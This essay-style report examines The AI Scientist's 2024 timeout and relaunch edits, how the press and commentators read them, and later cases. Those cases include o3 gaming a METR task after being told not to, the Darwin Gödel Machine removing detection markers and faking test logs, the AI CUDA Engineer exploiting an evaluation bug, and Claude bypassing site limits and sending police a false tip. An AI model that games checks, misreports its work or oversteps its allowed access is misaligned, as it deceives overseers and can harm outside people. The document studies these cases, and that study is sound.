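The two papers share authors, and Lu and colleagues repeated the phrase "minimal direct sandboxing" in their 2026 supplement, so neither a change of authors nor a change of mind explains the conflict.

The most likely explanation is that people use the word "sandbox" both strictly and loosely. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives a strict definition, in which a sandboxed program can see and use only the resources that somebody has explicitly allowed. Linux supports this with namespaces, which give a program its own view of things like the network and the list of running processes, and control groups, which limit how much memory or processor time it can use.

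*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity in AI research systems, uses "sandbox" in the loose sense. The file tools in its AgentSandbox component reject paths outside a workspace folder, and its shell commands start in that folder and stop after 60 seconds. The AI Scientist had something similar, with a two-hour timeout and a separate output folder for each experiment. People could fairly disagree over whether to call this a controlled sandbox or hardly a sandbox at all. When Dharna and colleagues introduce the story, they mention only the sandbox's "hardcoded time limits", which fits the loose sense.

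The words "in the code" leave open the possibility that the team ran the pipeline inside a container without building one into the software. The reported behaviour doesn't rule this out, because Docker, the best-known container program, does not limit memory or the number of processes by default. But any limits on processes or storage must have been loose, since a person had to stop the relaunching script and the checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte.

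The team may also have added a sandbox after the first incidents, but this fits badly with the developers' statement that the edits happened despite the sandbox. The developers don't mention a container around the 2024 runs in any of their accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether there was one.

### The recommendations and the later versions

The developers recommended containers, storage limits and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, and in 2026 they added a limit on processes. These measures address the relaunch, the checkpoints and, to some extent, the unfamiliar libraries. None is aimed at the timeout edit, although that was the behaviour the developers connected with AI safety. They may have thought the harness's own timeout was enough.

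Applying the internet recommendation to the whole pipeline would have cut the system off from any language model it reached online, because the recommendation was to block everything except Semantic Scholar. A user could allow connections to the model's provider as well, or could put only the experiment script in the container and leave the harness outside. The second option is safer because the pipeline searches the literature before and after the experiments, so the script needs no internet access once its data are on the machine.

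The code repositories for both versions of the system include a warning that the software runs code written by a language model, along with advice to use a container, leaving users to isolate the system themselves.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) introduced the second, template-free version. They wrote that the generated code is "immediately executed in a Python interpreter", with a limit of one hour per experiment and 15 hours per paper. A Python interpreter does not confine the code it runs, and the main text describes no container. In the 2026 Nature paper, Lu and colleagues described the same procedure, again without mentioning a container. Sakana AI's announcement of that paper lists limitations such as naive ideas and inaccurate citations, but not the risks of running generated code.

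In the supplement, Lu and colleagues write that the second version starts each experiment with Python's subprocess module, and that the generated code's interactions with the operating system are "limited to controlled file I/O within per-run working directories". This probably describes how the experiments are supposed to behave. The subprocess module doesn't restrict the programs it starts, and the experiments need a network connection to download datasets from Hugging Face. Taken literally, the sentence would describe a fairly strict sandbox, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "minimal direct sandboxing" in the same document. The prompt tells the model to save its results in a working folder, but that doesn't prevent a script from writing somewhere else.

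Unlike the original experiment prompt, the prompt for the second version tells the model that the code "should complete within" a stated time. The prompt for fixing bugs includes how long the last attempt took. Yamada and colleagues also describe the system suggesting more complex experiments if the main ones finish much faster than the time available. A model with this information can plan an experiment to fit the limit, instead of discovering the limit when a run fails.

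The developers became more permissive about libraries. They had listed unfamiliar imports as a safety concern, but in the new prompt they tell the model to "feel free to use any other packages" and say that all of them are already installed.

### Which limits would have stopped which behaviour

Sandboxes for generated code are designed partly to handle ordinary mistakes. *AgentBay* (2025), which describes a sandbox for AI agents, lists infinite loops and resource leaks among the faults expected from coding agents. The relaunch and the checkpoints were faults of this kind, whatever the model was trying to do, and standard engineering limits would have contained them.

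If the harness enforces the timeout from outside the files the model can edit, the model can't gain time by changing numbers in experiment.py. The released code already works this way, so the timeout edit would not have gained the model any time, unless the edit dates from an earlier version in which the only limit was in the script.

The released harness ends only the script it started, so copies of the script can survive. On Linux, a harness can instead put the script in a process group, a set of programs that it can stop together. Programs started through os.system normally stay in their parent's group, so stopping the group after two hours would have ended the copies along with the original. A script needs an extra command to leave its group, and a model that merely misunderstood its instructions would have no reason to add one.

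A cap on the number of processes can stop the copies before the timeout, but only if they multiply quickly. With a new copy every two seconds, a cap of 64 would take effect after about two minutes. If each copy trained for ten minutes before starting the next, the processes left over from repeated attempts would take more than five hours to reach the cap. Stopping the process group is more useful when the copies start slowly.

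If a network has ten million adjustable numbers and each checkpoint also stores the state of the training procedure, a checkpoint takes up roughly 120 megabytes, and 8,000 of them take up nearly a terabyte. A disk quota of 50 gigabytes would stop the script after about 400 checkpoints. The quota should apply to each experiment separately, because the pipeline works on many ideas at once and one script could otherwise fill the disk for all of them.

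A **network allowlist**, which lists the only addresses a program may contact, would stop a script from downloading a new library but not from importing one already on the machine. Importing a library runs code, and *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for research groups, gives this as the reason the system's sandbox is active from the first import.

The model was supposed to edit only the experiment files, but its scripts may have had the same permissions as the harness, which would have let them overwrite the harness's code. Making the harness files read-only would have prevented this. It would not have stopped any of the reported behaviours, because both screenshots show edits to experiment.py, which the model had to be able to change. But it would have prevented the confusion over what Sakana AI meant by the system's "own execution script".

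| Limit | Relaunch edit | Checkpoint at every step | Timeout edit | Unfamiliar libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout in the harness | Stops the original but not the copies | Stops the saving after two hours | Defeats it | No effect |
| Stopping the process group | Stops all copies after two hours | No added effect | No added effect | No effect |
| Cap on processes | Stops fast growth early and slow growth late | No effect | No effect | No effect |
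| Disk quota | No effect | Stops it | No effect | Limits the size of downloads |
| Network allowlist | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops downloads but not imports |
| Read-only harness files | No effect | No effect | No effect on the edit in the screenshot | Protects the harness from library code |

The first four limits are all routine, and together they would have contained everything except the libraries. They would also have kept the benefits the developers attributed to the lack of guardrails, because creating a missing folder or drawing an unexpected plot needs only ordinary access to the experiment's own files.

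### How other research agents limit their code

By 2026, isolation of this kind was common in coding agents. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with restricted network access and resource quotas. The settings of several research agents are also public, and each would have handled the 2024 edits differently.

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes one of the stricter designs. Each experiment runs in its own Docker container with 8 gigabytes of memory and a default time limit of five to ten minutes, and the system deletes the container afterwards. By default, the script can use the network while it installs software and fetches data, but not during the experiment. Before running any code, the system scans it for forbidden functions, including os.system and subprocess.run, and checks its imports against a list of permitted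 libraries.

This scan should have rejected the relaunch edit before it ran, because the model called os.system openly. Scans like this are good at catching mistakes but worse at catching deliberate evasion, since a programmer can often disguise a forbidden call. The published resource limits do not include a disk quota, but the short timeout also limits how much a script can write. If the 2024 script took two hours to write its terabyte, it would have written about 80 gigabytes in ten minutes.

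*AutoResearchClaw* also bans Python's signal module, which programmers often use to interrupt code that runs too long. A model therefore could not use it to add the kind of "mechanism to handle timeouts" that the model in the 2024 screenshot proposed. It could still compare the current time with a starting time, as the code in the screenshot did.

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes an agent that controls laboratory equipment. In the more permissive of its two modes, the experimenter has to approve each attempt to run or change code through a dialog box. A separate scan checks for calls such as os.system. A person who read the relaunch edit carefully would probably have rejected it. But The AI Scientist worked through hundreds of ideas with up to twenty attempts each, and approving every script would have removed much of the point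 of automating the research. Approval makes more sense when a bad command could damage an instrument.

*Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes an agent that runs studies with human participants, and its approach to time is the most relevant to the timeout edit. The coding agent sets its own timeout, up to a ceiling it cannot exceed. If The AI Scientist had worked this way, with a default of two hours and a ceiling of four, the change in the screenshot would have been a permitted way to get more time for a slow experiment, and the developers would still have had a firm limit on cost.

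The same system monitors the code's storage use and enforces a hard limit. It also checks each requested library for warning signs, such as a name that slightly misspells a popular library's name. These safeguards cover three of the four behaviours reported in 2024. The description of the safeguards does not specifically address the fourth, the relaunch.

### What such limits leave unsolved

An execution limit restricts what an edit can do, but it does not make the model choose the repair the developers wanted. If the harness enforces the timeout, a model could still waste all its attempts raising a number that has no effect. The repair loop can encourage workarounds because it returns every failure to the model as an error to fix. A model that reaches a disk quota, for example, might save fewer checkpoints or look for another disk.

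Dharna and colleagues expect this problem to get worse. They argue that a more capable system will treat guardrails "not as rules but as just another part of the environment". One of their examples is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolved computer programs to solve mathematical problems. According to Alex Novikov, who worked on it, FunSearch found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. The code being tested could evidently access the answer, so better isolation would have helped. But FunSearch kept the programs that scored well and built on them over many rounds. The AI Scientist had only a few attempts per experiment and no score for getting around a limit, so it was under much less pressure to find gaps.

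In another case from the same collection, a limit led to the intended solution. Researchers trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor, and it learned to stabilise the plasma with coils meant for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. The team removed those coils from its control and retrained it, and it then succeeded without the strain. The language model in The AI Scientist was not retrained between attempts, but a firm limit could have helped in a similar way if the model had been told in the error message that the harness controlled the time and that only a shorter experiment would finish.

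Even then, the model would have to shorten the experiment sensibly. It could meet the timeout by training for fewer steps, using less data or dropping a comparison that the paper needed. *MuninAI* points out that running code shows only that it "runs without error", not that the result is correct. For example, one paper by the second version of The AI Scientist scored high enough in peer review for acceptance at a workshop, and its code had run successfully. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data.

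## How reporters and commentators read the episode

Few of the people who wrote about the edits seem to have looked at the code. Most relied on Sakana AI's launch post, in which the company had written loosely that the system tried to "modify its own code", and some later retellings made the system sound far more rebellious than the post had. The more careful arguments took place on blogs and in comment threads. People there mostly agreed that the system was harmless, but disagreed about whether it had broken a rule and whether its behaviour was a warning about later systems.

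### The press

Ars Technica, a technology news site, had published a story by the day after the launch. Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* (2024) reproduces part of it. In that excerpt, Ars Technica wrote that the system had begun "unexpectedly modifying its own code" to get more time to work on a problem, then quoted the launch post, in which the system only "tried" to do this. Slashdot reported the attempt as a success in its headline.

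The phrase about having more time to work on a problem is also misleading, as are the many later references to the AI extending "its runtime". The time limit applied to the experiment script, and the language model was idle while the script ran. A longer timeout would have given a small neural network more time to train, but would not have given the language model more time to think or act.

Ars Technica was more careful about the danger, writing that the behaviour posed no immediate risk in a "controlled research environment", but that even software that isn't self-aware could do damage, perhaps by accident, if it could write and run code unsupervised. This was close to the developers' view that the main problem was weak isolation.

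Jack Clark (2024), in *Import AI 383*, stayed closest to the developers' wording. Under the label "Weird safety stuff", he quoted the paper's sentences about the time limit and added no interpretation. He left out the relaunch and the checkpoints. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 3.5 was one of the four models in the pipeline.

Other writers changed the story more:

- Fudzilla's *AI code writer extends its run time* (2024) got it backwards. Fudzilla wrote that the system had been writing code "so that it takes longer to run" and had started dragging projects out. In fact the experiments were already too slow, and the model wanted to let them finish.
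- The Digital Speaker's *When AI Starts Hacking Itself* turned separate incidents into one chain of events, in which extending the runtime led to "uncontrolled loops and massive data consumption". The loops came from the relaunch edit and the data presumably from the checkpoints. The developers reported both as happening in other runs, and neither resulted from a longer timeout.
- The Daily Galaxy's *This Was Bound to Happen* has the system trying to modify "the startup script that defined its runtime". That sounds like the file that launches The AI Scientist, but the screenshot shows an edit to experiment.py. The Daily Galaxy also wrote that the AI had acted "quietly", although the model had explained the change in plain English beside the code.
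- Talk Android's *AI stuns researchers by rewriting its own code to overcome limitations* moved the edit to the system's "own underlying code" and the incident to "a secure testing environment". The developers had described the sandboxing as minimal.
- *This moment was inevitable*, from July 2025, gives the system a new motive, which is "to escape human oversight". It also puts the launch in 2023, a year early.

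The last two titles that begin with inevitability are similar enough that one article may be a rewrite of the other. The developers' accounts and the screenshots contain nothing about avoiding human oversight.

The Daily Galaxy and Talk Android both left out the relaunch edit, the one that had caused trouble on a real machine. A script that endlessly relaunches itself looks like a bug, so it doesn't fit well into a story about an AI that wants more time. Within hours, one Slashdot reader joked that infinite recursion used to be called a bug and was now called AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's).

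Some outlets also changed the developers' practical advice. The Daily Galaxy dropped the recommendation to isolate the system. Talk Android kept it and added a table rating protective measures, which gives human approval for self-modifications a rating of "Very High". The developers had not recommended human approval for each edit, and Talk Android does not say who did.

### Mowshowitz's toy example

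In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz made the best-known argument that the edits were a warning. Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter about AI and worries a great deal about where the technology is heading. His title plays on the word *sakana*, which is Japanese for fish and sounds like the Hebrew word for danger.

Mowshowitz summed up three of the four behaviours in the 2024 paper as "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself." He said the system had sought these things in order to write a science paper, and he saw this as instrumental convergence. Simeon, a commentator he quoted, made the same point, saying that the agent had tried to remove obstacles to a "completely unrelated" goal.

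Mowshowitz called the episode a "harmless toy example" and did not think The AI Scientist itself was dangerous. He was pleased to have the example because such cases let people see a problem before it becomes serious. He expected more capable systems to do similar things with worse results.

Some of the three items in his summary are better examples than others. The timeout edit fits the theory reasonably well, because more running time is a resource that would have helped to finish the paper. The checkpoints don't fit, because they gained the system nothing. The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist, who had compared the screenshots with the released code, replied to Mowshowitz that this was "just the AI being dumb".

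"More copies of itself" is the most misleading of the three. The relaunch edit made copies of experiment.py, a program that trains a small network, and did not copy the language model. If the model was Claude Sonnet 3.5 or GPT-4o, it was running on its maker's computers, and the script could not have copied it. The script also did not contain the prompts and programs that made up the rest of The AI Scientist. The copies could fill a machine's memory but could not generate new ideas, edit code or write papers.

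Another commenter thought Mowshowitz was "way overconfident" given how few details were available. Mowshowitz could fairly answer that a toy example only has to resemble the real problem. But he also claimed that, in this case, the AI was "deliberately" editing the code to remove its restrictions. The model's stated reasons, visible in the screenshot he reproduced, give that claim little support.

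### EURISKO and the question of understanding

Mowshowitz also quoted several people who had reacted on social media, including Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written about long-term risks from technology. Sandberg thought the misbehaviour sounded very similar to that of EURISKO, a program from the late 1970s, and remarked that self-modifying systems are hard to stabilise.

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that worked with rules of thumb and could invent new ones, including rules for changing its rules. It scored each rule by how valuable it had been. In a famous case, a new rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that whenever the program discovered something valuable, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

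The comparison works well for surprise, since both programs found an easy way around what their developers wanted, but less well for self-modification. EURISKO's rules were part of the program, so a rule that gained a high score illegitimately would continue to influence what the program did. The AI Scientist changed only an experiment it was running, and the next project started from a clean template.

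Sandberg did not assume that the timeout edit was an example of instrumental convergence. He wrote that much depended on "how well it understood what it tried to do", and asked whether anyone knew how the system scored on situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. The commenter who found Mowshowitz overconfident gave a partial answer, saying that the models in the pipeline were generally bad at situational awareness.

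That is a reason for doubt, but a score would not resolve it. Nobody has published which of the four models made the edits, so it is unclear which score to look up. A general test would also not show whether the model understood this particular timer. The few words it wrote beside the code are more relevant, and they describe the timeout as a technical fault.

Sandberg's other argument is about developers' habits and does not depend on what the model understood. He wrote that developers exploring what a system can do will accept some risk, which is fine while the risk is low, but that they may get used to working that way. He compared this to ordinary computer security, where people built for capability first and have found it very hard to add protection afterwards. He feared that unsafe defaults would persist until a serious disaster, and that an expensive struggle with the "security debt"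 would follow.

Mowshowitz also called a sandbox the "bare minimum" for an AI that writes and runs its own code. A reader can accept that advice and still think the edits were mistakes, because a sandbox is just as useful against a bug. By 2026 many coding agents ran in isolated environments, but Sakana AI still left isolation to its users.

Two other reactions went beyond the evidence. The campaign group PauseAI wrote that such "bloopers" would stop being funny once AI could spread by itself across computers. This may be true, but the relaunching script spread only within one machine, and copying a program to other computers requires access to them. The researcher Davidad recalled an argument by Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, that agents under time pressure would learn to manage their memory, then learn about resources in general, then learn to seek power and finally to deceive. Davidad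 found it mildly encouraging that agents which "jump straight to deception" are easier to catch, though he expected better agents to be harder to catch.

Soares's argument is about learning over time, but the models in The AI Scientist were not learning from their experiments. The deception is also hard to find, since the model openly stated what it was changing.

### The junior engineer

In the comments on *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, one reader transcribed the model's explanations from the screenshots and said they sounded like a junior engineer. The commenter had seen junior engineers deal with a failing unit test (a small automatic check that a piece of code works) by increasing a timeout or changing what the test checked. They usually did this because they thought the goal was to get a green checkmark rather than to find out whether the code was correct. The commenter saw no sign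 that the model was intentionally seeking resources or creating new instances of itself, and thought it had used the first solution it came up with.

The commenter still found the behaviour concerning because, whether a system understands a barrier and gets around it or naively sees an obstacle to completing its task, "the end result is still misaligned behavior". The commenter shared much of Mowshowitz's worry but did not consider the edits conclusive evidence of instrumental convergence.

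The analogy fits the model's state of mind, as far as anybody can tell from a few lines of text, but it makes the edit look slightly worse than it was. An engineer who loosens a test loses the information the test was supposed to provide. The AI Scientist's timeout only limited how long experiments ran, and a network that trained for three hours would have produced results at least as informative as one that trained for two. If the edit had worked, it would have used more of the developers' computing time without making the paper any more misleading.

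The cause also matters, even if the result is the same. Telling the model in the prompt that the time limit was fixed would probably have prevented the edit if the model had misunderstood the task, but might have achieved nothing if it had known that the developers wanted the limit kept and had ignored them.

### Was there a rule to break?

Nostalgebraist replied that the behaviour was even less alarming than the junior-engineer comment suggested. The reply discussed which file the model had edited and what its prompts had said, and argued more broadly that the model had not crossed any line. Nostalgebraist distinguished between a limit imposed "as a rule of the game" and a "move" that a player can make one way or another. In chess, a player may move a bishop but may not reset the clock. Nostalgebraist thought changing the timeout in experiment.py was more like moving the bishop, because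 the timeout was in the file the model had been asked to change.

The two commenters used different standards. The first considered behaviour misaligned if it differed from what the developers wanted, and the developers clearly wanted shorter experiments. Nostalgebraist asked whether the model had violated any of its instructions. They can both be right, because the model did something unwelcome that nobody had ruled out.

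A chess player who has never heard of the clock and finds it among the pieces isn't cheating by moving it. "Bypassing" was likewise too strong a word for the edit, though that doesn't make the edit sensible.

Several Slashdot readers had expressed a similar view more bluntly. One called the story clickbait and said the language model had, unsurprisingly, chosen the most "braindead" way to fix a timeout, which was to lengthen it. The same reader pointed out that nobody had limited what the model could edit. Another thought that if the developers had failed to set boundaries, the results reflected on them and not on the AI.

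Jimmy Koppel gave the shortest version of this argument, which Scott Alexander quotes in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* on Astral Codex Ten. If Aider asks a language model to fix an error, and the error is a timeout, Koppel wrote, "What do you expect?" Alexander had searched for people who had looked into the matter in depth and found only Koppel. He concluded that the system had hacked itself "in the weakest sense of the term".

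Koppel is right that the repair loop invited this kind of edit, but the loop did not make it inevitable. Shortening the experiment would also have fixed the error, and 大嶋 saw timeouts but reported no such edit. The loop explains why the model changed something, but not why it raised the time limit instead of reducing the work.

### Harmless, or only explained?

Alexander accepted Koppel's explanation but was still uneasy. For years, people had said that an AI editing its own code to remove restrictions would be a sign of real danger. Now an AI had done something that fitted the description, and it turned out to be "a predictable consequence of a quirk in how the AI was set up". He expected the same to happen with every such sign, because what a machine does looks like a trick once people know how it works, so they never agree that the danger has arrived. He imagined a future in which everyone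 knows that AIs sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet and regards it as one more problem for the cybersecurity staff.

Alexander compared the episode with a test of o1, then OpenAI's newest model. The evaluators had asked o1 to break into a protected file, but had set up the test so badly that the file was unreachable. The model found a misconfigured part of the surrounding system and used it to start a new environment from which it could get the file. OpenAI described this as benign and within the range of ordinary system administration, and also said it showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking".

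That description is useful for the argument about Sakana AI because it allows both the ordinary explanation and the worrying one to be true. An AI that fixes whatever is in its way, with no malice and little understanding, could cause serious trouble if it were much more capable and had access to more important things than a training script. Mowshowitz and his critics often wrote as if they had to choose between the two explanations.

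The o1 case is stronger, though, because that model used a part of the system that the evaluators had not meant it to reach, whereas the AI Scientist's timeout edit was in a file it was supposed to change. Alexander's worry about explaining everything away is reasonable in general, but here the explanation not only makes the behaviour look boring but also shows that several of the frightening descriptions were false.

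### The dispute over fact-checking

Nostalgebraist was surprised that anyone needed to point out the problem with the checkpoints, but another commenter on Mowshowitz's post was not. This commenter claimed that pessimists about AI demand "extreme rigor from arguments for optimism" but rarely check arguments for pessimism in public, and that the same optimistic people usually correct the errors. As evidence, the commenter pointed to the users who had marked nostalgebraist's reply with approving reactions. The commenter wrote that it would have been a healthier sign if the correction had come from Mowshowitz or from Eliezer Yudkowsky, gwern or habryka, three other prominent writers in the same community. The commenter set aside whether optimists have the same fault.

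Habryka replied that this was false, saying that all four people on the list often criticised bad arguments for pessimism and that habryka had been among the most vocal critics of work on AI and bioterrorism. In this case, habryka had started writing a correction, but stopped after seeing that nostalgebraist had already made the right points, and strongly upvoted that comment. Habryka offered to find at least three examples for each of the four people, but preferred not to spend the time unless it mattered to the other commenter.

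One thread can't settle a question about a whole community's habits. After someone posts a thorough correction, others have little reason to add one, so their silence is almost no evidence of whether they would have checked. Reactions are also a poor measure, because they did not include habryka's upvote. A fair test would compare how often the same people correct claims that support their view and claims that contradict it, and neither side provided such a count.

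The first commenter has a better case about Mowshowitz's original post, which presented three behaviours as one pattern without asking what was being copied or whether the storage was useful. But the sceptics also made mistakes. Koppel wrote about the model "removing the timeout", when the screenshot shows it raising the limit from two hours to four. The Slashdot reader who complained of clickbait objected that the launch post had never called the behaviour unexpected, but the developers used that word in their paper.

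## Later cases in which agents altered timers, checks or limits

The commenters were arguing partly about things nobody had recorded, such as whether the model knew the developers wanted to keep the limit. Researchers have since published several similar cases with better records. In two of them, agents kept gaming a task after their instructions had ruled out the shortcut.

### A training script scored on its speed

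RE-Bench is a set of machine learning tasks from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. In one task, the agent receives a script that trains an existing language model a little further, and has to make the script run faster without changing the result. This is almost the reverse of the 2024 case, in which the model tried to get more time for a training script that was too slow.

METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model gamed this task in almost every run. A software engineer on an AI safety course then spent a week repeating the test and described the results in *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*.

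The score was the logarithm of the running time in seconds, and lower was better. To be valid, the newly trained model also had to match a reference model closely enough that the differences between their weights added up to less than 5.3. A copy of the reference model would have a difference of zero, so an agent could pass the check by copying it and skipping the training. Copying would also lower the score far more than legitimately speeding up the training. If the logarithm is natural, halving a five-minute run lowers the score by about 0.7, while finishing in five seconds lowers it by about 4.1.

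With the ordinary instructions, o3 gamed the task in all ten runs, according to a second language model used to judge the transcripts. OpenAI hides most of o3's reasoning, but the engineer saw fragments such as "There's a hack" and "Real training is unnecessary for scoring".

Up to this point, the instructions apparently did not forbid o3 from copying, much as the instructions in The AI Scientist had not forbidden the model from extending its time limit. The engineer then added a sentence saying that o3 could not just copy the reference model and had to train its own. When that made no difference, the engineer rewrote the whole prompt and included the ban on copying in a list of requirements, but o3 still gamed the task. The post gives no separate counts for these two versions.

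A vaguer sentence worked much better. When the engineer wrote that "any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification", o3 gamed three runs out of ten and tried ordinary ways to speed up training in the other seven. With so few runs, the true rate after the warning could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but a drop this large would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand. The warning did not define cheating, so o3 must have been able to tell, at least roughly, which solutions the engineer would object to.

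Finally, the engineer rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague who was going to lunch, and o3 went back to gaming it. The engineer suspected that o3 had recognised the request as fake. That may be right, since o3 had mentioned an "autograder environment" in earlier runs. But the new version also left out the ban on copying and the threat of disqualification, so the test can't separate the effect of realism from that of these omissions.

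The judge is the weakest part of the study. The engineer found it accurate on a few clear examples but did not evaluate it thoroughly. Still, the post includes the prompts and links to the judge's code, so anyone with enough graphics processors can repeat the test.

### Markers that the agent was told to keep

Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory reported another case in 2025. Cong Lu, who had co-led The AI Scientist, was again one of the researchers. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Each new version attempts a set of programming problems and joins an archive of versions that later ones can build on. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% in this way. The phrase "modifying its own code", which was misleading in 2024, is literally true of this system. A change to one version can affect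 all its descendants.

The agent sometimes claimed to have used tools when it had not. In one example, it wrote a log showing that the unit tests had passed, although it had never run them. The log became part of the text it was working from, and it later treated the log as proof that its changes were sound. Sakana AI counts this as reward hacking, which seems doubtful because the agent was misled by its own log, and language models often invent text that resembles what would normally come next.

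To try to fix the problem, the developers wrote a function that scored the agent on whether it made up its tool use, and asked it to improve that score. The function relied on special markers, which they explicitly told the agent not to remove. Many versions of the agent did make up less tool use. In some cases, however, the agent removed the markers, so the function could no longer detect made-up tool use, and one of these versions got a perfect score.

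This is much stronger evidence of gaming than the timeout edit, because the developers had stated the rule and breaking it raised a score the system was optimizing. The agent's intent is less certain. A version that dropped the markers by accident, perhaps while tidying output, would have got the same perfect score as one that dropped them on purpose. The explicit instruction makes an accident less likely but does not rule it out.

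The developers ran all of this in a sandbox, with human supervision and strict limits on web access. These measures did not protect the markers, which were evidently in code the agent could change. The developers noticed the removal because they kept a record of every change to the agent and reviewed it. The AI Scientist's developers had also stored copies of their files but never published a review of them.

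### Fast programs that avoided the correctness check

A few months earlier, in February 2025, Sakana AI had announced the AI CUDA Engineer. This system rewrites common machine learning operations as CUDA kernels, small programs that run directly on Nvidia's graphics processors. It starts with code written in PyTorch, a machine learning library, generates many alternative kernels and builds on the fastest ones that give the right answer. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

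Some of the performance gains claimed for Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer" were false. Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had bypassed the evaluation. In a response quoted in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had used it in a number of cases to avoid the correctness check.

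A program that skips the work runs very fast, so when the check fails to catch it, it gets one of the best times. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, by the makers of the benchmark that Sakana AI had used, describes several common forms of this. Some programs do no computation, while others contain a proper kernel but call a simpler, ready-made routine instead.

Sakana AI later measured how much such loopholes can inflate results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer system of the same kind on 200 of the benchmark's 250 tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with known loopholes, so about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. Some of the fake speed-ups were 50 to 120 times.

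These figures are the best measurement of how much gaming inflated results in any of these cases. They do not show how many programs cheated, because excluding the tasks also removed any honest programs written for them. The team also built a stricter test that runs each program with several different inputs and starting states, which makes it harder to pass with a program that works in only one case.

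Outsiders could check the original results too, because Sakana AI had published an archive of about 30,000 kernels. More than a year after the announcement, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used the archive for a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers took the fastest kernel that Sakana AI had recorded as correct and reviewed its code without running it. If the kernel gamed the task or just called PyTorch to do the work, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

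The AI CUDA Engineer could have exploited the flaw without understanding it, because it kept whatever programs were fast and passed the check, even if they passed because of a bug. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* defines reward hacking without reference to intent. An agent counts as reward hacking when the measure it can see improves but the real objective does not, which the study tests using tasks held back from the agent. The study covers thousands of attempts by three leading models.

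The timeout edit would not count as reward hacking by this definition, because no score rose as a result of it.

### Restrictions on real websites

The agents in these cases were working towards a score. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers its staff's ordinary work with its model Claude, and some of the cases involved real websites run by US government agencies.

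Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories, two of which involve getting past a restriction. In one, Claude reached data that a website offered only to people who had an access token or paid a fee. In the other, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which it uses to read web pages.

The fetch tool's limit is the closest parallel to the 2024 timeout. An agent that hits such a limit mid-task may see only that a request failed, not whether someone chose the limit for a reason. But while the AI Scientist could edit a number in a file it had been told to change, Claude had to bring in an outside service, which looks less like an ordinary repair.

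The best-documented incident belongs to a different category, in which Claude submitted sensitive forms it should not have. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it happened on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

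Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model had been told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms in general.

The AI Scientist's experiment prompt had the same kind of gap, since it did not mention time limits. But the defence that nobody had forbidden the action is weaker for the false murder tip. The other prohibitions made it fairly obvious that the model was supposed to avoid affecting real people, and such a tip is arguably destructive. The AI Scientist's 2024 prompt contained no comparable hints about whose limit the model was changing.

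The police said the tip had been marked as spam and that nobody had passed it on to investigators. Anthropic says the real-world impact of all the cases it has identified was minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic withheld some detail, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the websites. That is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders relying mostly on the company's summary of its own model's behaviour. For the false tip, they also have the police's account.

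### Differences between tasks and models

How often such behaviour appears depends partly on how many tasks allow it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that use the command line. Leading models could game 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description.

That rate is a share of tasks and doesn't show how often an agent would game them. A model that can game one task in six might do so rarely in normal use, or whenever it gets the chance. Zhong and colleagues point out that such flaws also distort the training signal when developers use the tasks for training. A model could then be rewarded for getting past a check and do the same in other work. Reward hacking could have led to the timeout edit in this way, but a 2026 survey of benchmarks is very indirect evidence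 about how models released in 2024 were trained.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compares five models in four situations, including a version of a METR task and two scenarios about being shut down. OpenAI's o3 gamed the tasks by far the most, often when told not to, followed by OpenAI's o1-preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less than its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

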